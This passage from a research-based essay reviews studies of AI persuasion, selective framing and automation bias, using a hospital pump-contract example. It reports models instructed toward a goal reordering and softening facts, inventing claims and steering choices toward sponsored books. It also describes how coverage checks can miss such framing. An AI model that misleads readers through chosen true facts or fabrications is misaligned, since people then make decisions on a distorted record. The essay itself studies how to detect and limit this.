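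Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. This system would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while models in an average condition made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to it would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also 15 or 16 accurate ones instead of about five.

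False claims do not seem to make these systems persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts making them up.

Readers did not correct for false claims. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

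### What a filter would remove

A filter that deleted the sentences most likely to influence the buyer would first delete the report of a failed alarm test, which is the buyer's best reason not to renew the contract.

A cruder control could limit how much the model says. The brief, slow version of the AI gives a rough idea of the effect. It made about two-thirds fewer claims than the normal version but was only about 30% less persuasive. Participants also rated it about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned.

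How much readers lose from a limit on length depends on why many claims persuade them, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not settle. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader cares about. In both cases, the limit removes real reasons. But readers may instead treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents. If so, the limit would remove some influence that they are better off without.

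Deleting only the false claims would leave much of the persuasion in place, though readers would lose nothing they need. At 0.3 points per claim, removing every false claim from the most persuasive system's output would reduce its effect by about 2 points out of 15.9. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the claims cause the persuasion associated with them and that true and false claims persuade equally well.

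Accuracy mattered much more for persuasion about conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief after these conversations fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its success in arguing against conspiracies hardly changed. The increase in belief was smaller partly because the model refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, but its arguments were also weaker when it did try. A very accurate fact-checking filter might have a similar effect, though the instruction itself was given in advance and so is not an output-side control.

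These results are probably compatible. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model restricted to true claims can make less of a case for them. Political questions usually have plenty of facts on both sides, as does the pump contract, with five favourable findings and seven unfavourable ones. Checking accuracy should help most when the conclusion is false, and much less when someone selects facts to support a bad decision.

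### From opinions to decisions

A change of opinion does not always change a decision. If the buyer renews whenever their confidence in the pumps is above 50 out of 100, a ten-point increase changes the decision of a buyer at 45 but not of one at 20. However, in the comparison with experts, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

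Some experiments have measured actions directly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

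The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This somewhat complicates the case against filters, because a buyer who already leans towards renewal may need encouragement to act more than another reason. But the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that blocking any one of them would probably not achieve much.

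Models can also influence how people spend money. In the final experiment of the comparison with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, which used concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Akbulut and colleagues found less consistent effects. Their models made people significantly more willing to commit a small bonus than information cards did in the investment experiments, but not in the health or public policy experiments.

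In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Listing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference on its own, so the increase came from what the chatbot wrote. Fewer than a quarter of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias, and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce how often people chose them.

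The stakes were very low, however, and much lower than for a hospital choosing a pump. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, most people took the dollar. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, so it may have steered many of them between books they liked about equally.

The participants in these experiments were also mostly paid volunteers who did not have to justify their choices to an employer. A professional buyer may know the subject, consult colleagues and check the reports, all of which should help. Knowledge alone may not help much, though. In the comparison with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

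The effect fades considerably over time. After a month, about a third of the shift remained in the American election experiment, and around 40% in the 2025 experiments on policy issues. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. This is reassuring about a single conversation long before an election, but not about a buyer who reads the summary and signs the contract on the same day.

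Political campaigns also have trouble getting people to talk to a chatbot. Noels and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of getting voters to engage currently limits campaigns' use of chatbots, even though chatbots are about as persuasive per person as video advertisements. The pump supplier does not have this problem, because the buyer reads the summary as part of the job.

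## How true statements can mislead

A model can persuade the hospital buyer using only true claims, by choosing which ones to present. Selective framing means misleading someone through the choice, order and emphasis of individually true statements. It is a particular problem for output-side controls because the most obvious check, comparing each sentence with the facts, won't detect it.

### Lies, errors and honest summaries

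A lie and an honest error both contain a false statement, and they differ only in whether the writer knew it was false. Selective framing misleads without any false statement, and it is harder to distinguish from honest summarising because every summary leaves something out. A reasonable test of an honest summary is whether a careful reader would draw roughly the same conclusion from it as from the full record, however much detail it omits.

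In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied how negotiators actively use true statements to create a false impression, which they call paltering. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means passively failing to disclose something relevant. Suppose someone asks a manager about next year's sales, which the manager expects to be flat. Saying "I expect sales to grow" would be a lie, but truthfully saying that sales have grown consistently for ten years would be a palter.

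In one experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer always planned to develop it commercially. When asked, some buyers admitted this and some claimed they would build housing. Others paltered, giving true but misleading answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

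| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The small differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. Sellers also trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth, so they had no warning of the palter.

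Journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors, over concerns about their data. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of where this paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she was not involved in collecting data for the land experiment, and the fourth doesn't know. The same three say she was involved in a survey of 184 executives, 52% of whom reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations. That figure therefore deserves more caution than the land experiment's results.

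### The pumps in numbers

Suppose the hospital buyer starts with even odds that the pumps are sound, each of the five favourable findings doubles those odds, and each of the seven unfavourable ones halves them. Together, the twelve findings multiply the odds by 2⁵ and divide them by 2⁷, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the pumps are sound.

| What the buyer reads | Odds that the pumps are sound | Probability |
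|---|---|---|
| All twelve findings | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Five favourable, one unfavourable | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two favourable, four unfavourable | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| All twelve, with one failure reported as a pass | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The summary with five favourable findings and one unfavourable one puts the buyer at 94% instead of 20%, though every sentence in it would pass a fact-check. The unfavourable finding may even make it look balanced. The summary with two favourable and four unfavourable findings leaves out just as much, but it is honest by the test above because the buyer ends up at 20% whether they read the summary or all the findings.

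In the last row, the supplier lies by reporting one failure as a pass. This quadruples the odds, as does leaving out two failures. A supplier who can leave out six failures therefore has little need to lie.

In practice, findings vary in importance and can overlap. A failed alarm should count for far more than a scratched casing, and two inspectors reporting the same fault provide less evidence than two separate faults would. Unequal weights probably make the problem worse, because a supplier could then get a large effect by leaving out only the one or two most important findings.

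### Telling the reader that something is missing

The misled buyer reached 94% by treating six findings as the whole record. Suppose the purchasing system adds one line to the page with the total number of findings the inspectors recorded, which is twelve. A buyer who assumes the missing six are all unfavourable counts five favourable and seven unfavourable findings and returns to 20%.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explains why this suspicion can be correct. In his model, a salesman has a fixed number of pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, perhaps because the law requires truth in advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

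To see why, suppose that one of the pump supplier's six missing findings is favourable. The sceptical buyer counts it as unfavourable, so revealing it would quadruple the odds in the supplier's favour. The supplier therefore reveals it and every other favourable finding. Only unfavourable findings stay hidden, and hiding them achieves nothing because the buyer already counts them as unfavourable.

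This works only if the buyer knows how many findings there are. An inspection database has a definite number of entries, but nobody can count everything relevant written about a pump. Without a count, a short list might mean that the supplier is hiding something or had little to report.

The reader also has to be sceptical enough of missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A buyer who renews a pump contract every few years gets very little such feedback.

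Extreme scepticism can also cause a large error when the summary is honest. If the buyer reads the summary of two favourable and four unfavourable findings, learns that there are twelve, and assumes that the other six are unfavourable, the count becomes two against ten. The odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%, whereas the full record supports 20%. A buyer who cannot tell whether the model is neutral or works for the supplier doesn't know which assumption to make. The page would be safer if it gave both totals, five favourable and seven unfavourable, as the fixed form described earlier does.

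### Misleading a rational reader with one bit

True statements can sway even a perfectly rational reader who knows that the writer wants to influence them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

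With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30. A defendant with that result is guilty with probability 30/60, or one half, and the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and the judge acquits them. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor can't do any better, because adding one more innocent person to the "guilty" group would make guilt less likely than innocence, and the judge would stop convicting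 anyone.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. The judge reaches the right verdict for 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, or 70 out of 100, and would also be right 70 times by acquitting everyone.

The investigation produces a single bit, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never needs more than this when the receiver has only two options, because a signal that recommends an action can do as well for the sender as any more detailed one. Restricting a model to "renew" or "do not renew" may therefore not protect a hospital's buyers. Suppose that 30% of contracts deserve renewal, and buyers renew whenever a contract is at least as likely as not to deserve it. A supplier's tool that recommends every good contract and three in seven of the bad ones will get 60% of all contracts renewed.

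Checking individual answers would not reveal the bias, since a "renew" is as likely to be right as wrong. The bias is in the rule that connects contracts to answers, and it becomes visible only over many contracts. If the hospital tracked how its renewals turned out, it would find that half were mistakes.

Restricting the output still helps somewhat, because it removes the supplier's control over wording. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends the prosecutor's model by letting the sender choose a framing, such as an advertising slogan, that shifts the receiver's belief before any evidence arrives. Suppose warm language about the supplier raises the buyer's starting estimate from 30% to 40%, while the true figure stays at 30%. The tool can now recommend two-thirds of the bad contracts before the buyer becomes too doubtful to renew. The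 hospital then renews 30% + (2/3 × 70%), or about 77% of contracts. Under these assumptions, limiting the tool to one bit brings renewals back down to 60%, still twice the 30% that should be renewed.

The prosecutor's result requires that the judge knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor can't alter its outcome. A deployed model is a bit like that investigation because it applies the same instructions to every contract, but the buyer usually doesn't know the instructions, and the supplier can change them. A buyer who trusts the tool too much could renew more than 60% of contracts, and one who distrusts it completely will ignore even its good advice.

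### What models do with the facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models frame facts selectively when an institution wants a particular outcome. It used 160 scenarios in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and law, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision. Twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, summarised the same facts in the same shuffled order under two sets of instructions. One asked for a neutral summary. The other gave the model a role and a goal, for example as a health-plan specialist whose programme aimed to enrol more families, but did not tell it to mislead anyone.

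The models' summaries included almost all the unfavourable facts, 99.6% under neutral instructions and 98.5% when the models had a goal. The order of the facts changed more. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The wording also shifted in favour of the goal in all twelve models, by an average of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

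One pair of summaries described an insurance plan with an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900. The neutral version gave the figure without comment, while the version with a goal called it "just $8,900". The second version also described the plan's refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net" and said this kept premiums low, which was not among the facts. Checking the summary against the source could catch the claim about premiums but not the word "just".

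These models reordered and reworded facts, whereas the supplier's tool in the pump example dropped six findings. Reordering and rewording would not affect the idealised buyer, who multiplies the same numbers whatever order they come in. The scenarios had only six facts each, so the models had little reason to leave any out. We can't tell from this experiment what they would do with a hundred findings and room for ten.

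Whether this kind of framing does harm therefore depends on how readers respond. Giannouris and colleagues had two reviewers compare 50 pairs of summaries alongside the full facts, without telling them which summary came from a model with a goal. For the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, the reviewers picked the goal-driven summary as too favourable in 56% of judgements, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the smallest. This suggests that people can recognise what the measurements detect, but nobody in the study made a decision based on a summary.

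De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, provide some evidence that wording alone affects people's judgement. They had a model rewrite factual claims in five styles, for example by adding that a claim is "widely acknowledged", and collected 2,400 human judgements of whether the claims were true. The style affected how often people accepted false claims, but did not reliably affect how often they accepted true ones. The effect on false claims was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). It appeared among people who said they knew the topic well, so a hospital may not be able to rely on its buyers' experience to protect against it.

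### When nobody intends to mislead

A model with no goal may also present information in a way that leads people to bad decisions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) call this rhetorical misalignment. They gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer.

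Reading the models' analyses raised people's overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5% across 939 responses. On average across the models, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. In 35% of these switches, the model's own answer was wrong, so presentation was not the cause. But in 19 cases, people switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that had reached the right one. One participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer because a phrase about cell regulation in the model's explanation seemed to point to another option.

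To separate wording from content, Cheng and colleagues gave each model the same pool of neutrally worded claims to write up. They then had DeepSeek-V3.1 simulate two readers of the results, one instructed to reason rationally and the other to show common human biases. With GPT-5.1's text, the two readers scored almost the same, at 92.3% and 91.9%. With text from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the rational reader scored 80.1% and the biased one 74.0%.

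For most models, the two simulated readers disagreed more often when the model also chose what information to include. With GPT-5.1, disagreement rose from 1.1% of questions to 9.9%. This fits the idea that choosing the facts gives a model more influence than wording them. But a model told to act biased may not make the same mistakes as a doctor, so these figures are weak evidence about people. We also can't tell from the experiment with real participants how much of the harm came from wording.

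### Checking a summary against its source

If a summary has a fixed source, a program can check how much of that source the summary covers. The program first splits the source into separate facts and labels each one as favourable or unfavourable to the decision. It then splits the summary into sentences and has a language model list which facts each sentence states. Finally, it compares the share of favourable facts that the summary includes with the share of unfavourable ones.

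The misleading pump summary includes all five favourable findings and one of the seven unfavourable ones, a gap of 86 percentage points. The honest summary includes two of the favourable findings and four of the unfavourable ones, a gap of 17 points in the other direction. The purchasing system could hold back any summary with a large gap, or add the missing findings. Adding them seems better, since the buyer then loses no information.

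The matching step seems to work fairly well. Giannouris and colleagues checked 100 sentences by hand, each against six facts, and agreed with the automatic matcher on 587 of the 600 decisions. That figure overstates the matcher's accuracy a little, because most of the decisions were easy cases where the fact was absent. The matcher missed 11 of the 65 mentions they found by hand, mainly in sentences that compressed or combined facts.

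A bigger problem is that a coverage check would have passed most of the summaries in their experiment. All six facts appeared in 93% of the summaries by models with a goal, compared with 97% of the neutral ones. To catch misleading summaries that include every fact, a program would also have to measure order and wording. Order is easy to measure and fix, for instance by listing findings in the order the inspectors used. Wording is harder to judge. The automatic judge agreed exactly with a human check on 79 of 100 examples, which is good enough to compare averages but would produce many mistakes on individual summaries. The system could avoid having to judge wording by showing the inspectors' own sentences, but the buyer would have more to read.

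Developers can also reduce the problem before the model writes anything. When Giannouris and colleagues added an instruction not to omit, soften or amplify any fact, the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds in the two small models they tested. But a supplier that wants customers to renew their contracts has no reason to include such an instruction.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a fact and how much each fact matters. A simple coverage score gives a failed alarm and a scratched casing equal weight, so a summary that mentioned the casing but left out the alarm would lose only one point. The hospital could give safety findings more weight, but it would have to set the weights in advance and might not anticipate a new kind of fault.

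Often there is no fixed source. If the buyer asks a chatbot whether the pumps are any good, the model may answer from its training data or a web search, and there is no complete list of facts to compare the answer with. A program can still check each claim, as fact-checking assistants do, but it can't calculate what share of the relevant facts the answer left out. The hospital could create a fixed source by requiring the model to work only from the inspection database, but then the model couldn't use any helpful information that the database doesn't contain.

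Even a complete summary of a fixed source can mislead if someone with an interest in the outcome shaped the source. The prosecutor in the courtroom example reported every result but chose which tests to run. A pump manufacturer that pays for its own inspections can do the same by commissioning tests that its pumps are likely to pass. A summary of those inspections could score 100% for coverage, keep every finding in its original order and wording, and still lead the buyer to renew a bad contract.

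## Why people accept automated advice unchecked

In most versions of the pump example, the buyer could have caught the problem by opening the inspection reports. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it independently, including failing to notice what it leaves out. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that helps doctors make decisions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

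Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for instance by renewing the contract because they read in the summary that the alarm passed. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, for instance a dosing fault that was left out of the summary and that the buyer never looked for. Reducing one error can increase the other. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that when a system gives no answer in low-confidence cases, the harm from automation bias falls overall but false negatives rise. Presumably some people take the missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

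### Persuasion, complacency and reasonable trust

Unlike persuasion, automation bias needs no argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came without reasons, so the radiologists were not persuaded in the ordinary sense.

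Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has seemed reliable. A buyer who has stopped opening the reports is complacent even if every summary has been accurate. Automation bias can occur without complacency, as when a radiologist examines an image carefully and still accepts the wrong suggestion.

Trusting a system that is usually right can be reasonable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI model that reads tissue images. The model was wrong in 2.3% of the cases. In 9.1% of all the cases, pathologists who had been wrong without the model were right with it.

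### Measuring over-reliance

How often people follow advice doesn't show whether they trust it too much. A better measure compares people's accuracy without advice with their accuracy when the advice is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or a confident wrong one to each puzzle.

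| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Over-reliance lowered people's scores by 14.3 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong, while good advice raised them by 25.2 points. Both figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

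Average accuracy can hide this harm. If people kept responding in the same way, they would score 47.3% on average with a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time, slightly better than with no chatbot. A hospital that measured only the average would approve a chatbot that gave wrong answers most of the time.

### Why skipping the check can make sense

Checking takes effort, and the system is usually right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that these two facts are enough to make even a perfectly rational person over-rely on the system, despite knowing how accurate it is.

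In their model, a person gains *g* for a correct decision, loses *b* for an incorrect one, and spends effort worth *c* to solve the problem alone. The system is right with probability *P*(AI) and the person with probability *P*(H). Accepting the advice is worth *P*(AI) × *g* − (1 − *P*(AI)) × *b* on average. Solving the problem alone is worth the same expression with *P*(H) in place of *P*(AI), minus *c*. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

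*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *c* / (*g* + *b*).

Suppose a correct decision gains £10, an incorrect one loses £10, and the effort costs £2. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1, so someone who is right 90% of the time should accept advice from any system that is right at least 80% of the time.

The hospital buyer faces a similar choice. Suppose that one summary in 50 is seriously wrong, and that checking a summary against the reports costs £15 in time and catches every error. A bad contract costs the hospital £5,000, but the buyer faces only an awkward meeting, which they would pay £200 to avoid. Each check therefore prevents an average loss of £100 for the hospital (£5,000/50) but only £4 for the buyer (£200/50), so spending £15 on it is worthwhile for the hospital but not for the buyer. Over 10,000 contracts, skipping the checks saves £150,000 in time and lets through about 200 errors that cost £1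 million.

The number of contracts doesn't change whether each check is worthwhile, so a buyer who had to pay the £5,000 personally should check even the first one. But the number does change what people see, because a buyer who skips ten checks has an 82% chance of encountering no errors, while the hospital as a whole will certainly see some. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models this conflict by giving the worker and the institution separate gains from success and losses from failure.

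Some evidence supports the cost-benefit account. People defer to a system more as its advice becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Holstein and colleagues tested whether payment changes behaviour by asking 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they solved the image themselves when the AI had low confidence.

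The first group accepted the advice outright on 50.5% of images, the second on 13.0% and the third on 19.9%. Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Many people in the second group collected the bonus by choosing to "solve" the image and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%. So people respond to the effort and rewards of checking, but paying them to follow advice less often doesn't necessarily teach them when to follow it.

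*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Collins, Jurafsky and Hawkins, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, in which participants often used AI for simple tasks even when it saved no meaningful time or effort, and overestimated how much it saved. Using AI once also made them more likely to use it again in the same session. Some unchecked acceptance is therefore probably habit, which better incentives may not change.

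### What people learn from a system's mistakes

A tool that keeps making mistakes should eventually lose the buyer's trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, which established the adviser's track record, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" model always argued for the wrong one. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

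In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model's final piece of advice was always false and contradicted an answer the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. Some students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons.

| Adviser | Followed final false advice, with feedback | Followed final false advice, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful model, conversation | 67% | 38% |
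| Unhelpful model, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Helpful model, hint only | 25% | 19% |
| Unhelpful model, hint only | 6% | 16% |

Students learned to distrust the unhelpful model when they received feedback. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of them. The helpful model persuaded 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hints had less effect than conversations, but 17% of the students who saw a hint still gave up a correct answer they had been confident in. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

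The 67% is also worrying, because these students had correctly learned that the model was reliable, and most of them then followed it when it was wrong. Feedback can make people more vulnerable to the errors of a system that is usually right, even though it protects them from a system that is always wrong.

Feedback also protected students less when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the student had little confidence about, and the model's advice on it was false about half the time. With feedback, 61% of students still sided with a model that had just been wrong four times in a row, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, 89% sided with it, almost the same as the 90% who sided with a model that had always been right. Students who got feedback realised that the unhelpful model was often wrong, but thought it was about as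 likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A buyer who caught a false summary might have the same trouble telling whether the tool was poor or its supplier was dishonest.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Participants agreed with the model in the end in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. On the final question, agreement with the model rose from 55% when its record was mixed to 90% when it was perfect. The record made little difference for human advisers, with agreement at 45% and 51%. One possible reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain the answers well that researchers told them to argue for. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model.

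Participants also trusted the model before it had any track record. When an adviser disagreed with them in a first conversation, the model persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

Arguing for the truth gave the models only a limited advantage. Across the experiments, a model was about 17 points more likely to succeed with a true answer than a false one when the participant was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more likely when the participant was 50% confident. True answers had no advantage when the model gave only a one-line hint. People often ask a model about things they don't know, so they may be unable to tell good advice from bad when they want help.

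Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and a buyer with a job at stake might take more care. Shaw and Nave tested something close to this with another 450 people, offering some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, along with immediate feedback. Those people rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. But their accuracy was also higher without the chatbot, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%, and it rose less when the chatbot was wrong, from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with the incentives and feedback, and by about 12 without them. The difference may be noise, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm.

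### Trials with professionals

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably produce better decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did no better than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and finds that most of them overlooked ways for people to learn, such as feedback on outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when participants received feedback and worse results when they did not. Because this compares different studies, it can't establish that feedback caused the difference.

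Doctors with training in AI also follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

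In a trial, physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the loss came from receiving bad advice and how much from missing good advice.

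Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with links to medical sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% after revision. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

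Physicians were more willing to follow the model's answer when sources seemed to support it, whether or not it was right. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34.0% otherwise. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 cases with it. These case counts are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in themselves.

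Explanations can also fail to protect people from a model's errors. Sarah Jabbour's team found that biased AI models for medical images lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 points, and still lowered it by about nine when the models explained their predictions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how often automation bias occurs in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs of doctors adopting the chatbot's assessments. An automatic classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

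### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite error and underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the possible benefit.

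Training may help people use good advice. In a trial with 60 physicians trained in AI, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians who used AI did better than those with conventional resources, whether they saw its assessment before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

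A control that only makes people more suspicious could make their decisions worse. In the image experiment by Holstein and colleagues, the targeted bonus reduced acceptance of the AI's advice from 73.4% to 52.3% on images where the AI tends to outperform people.

### When more trust does harm

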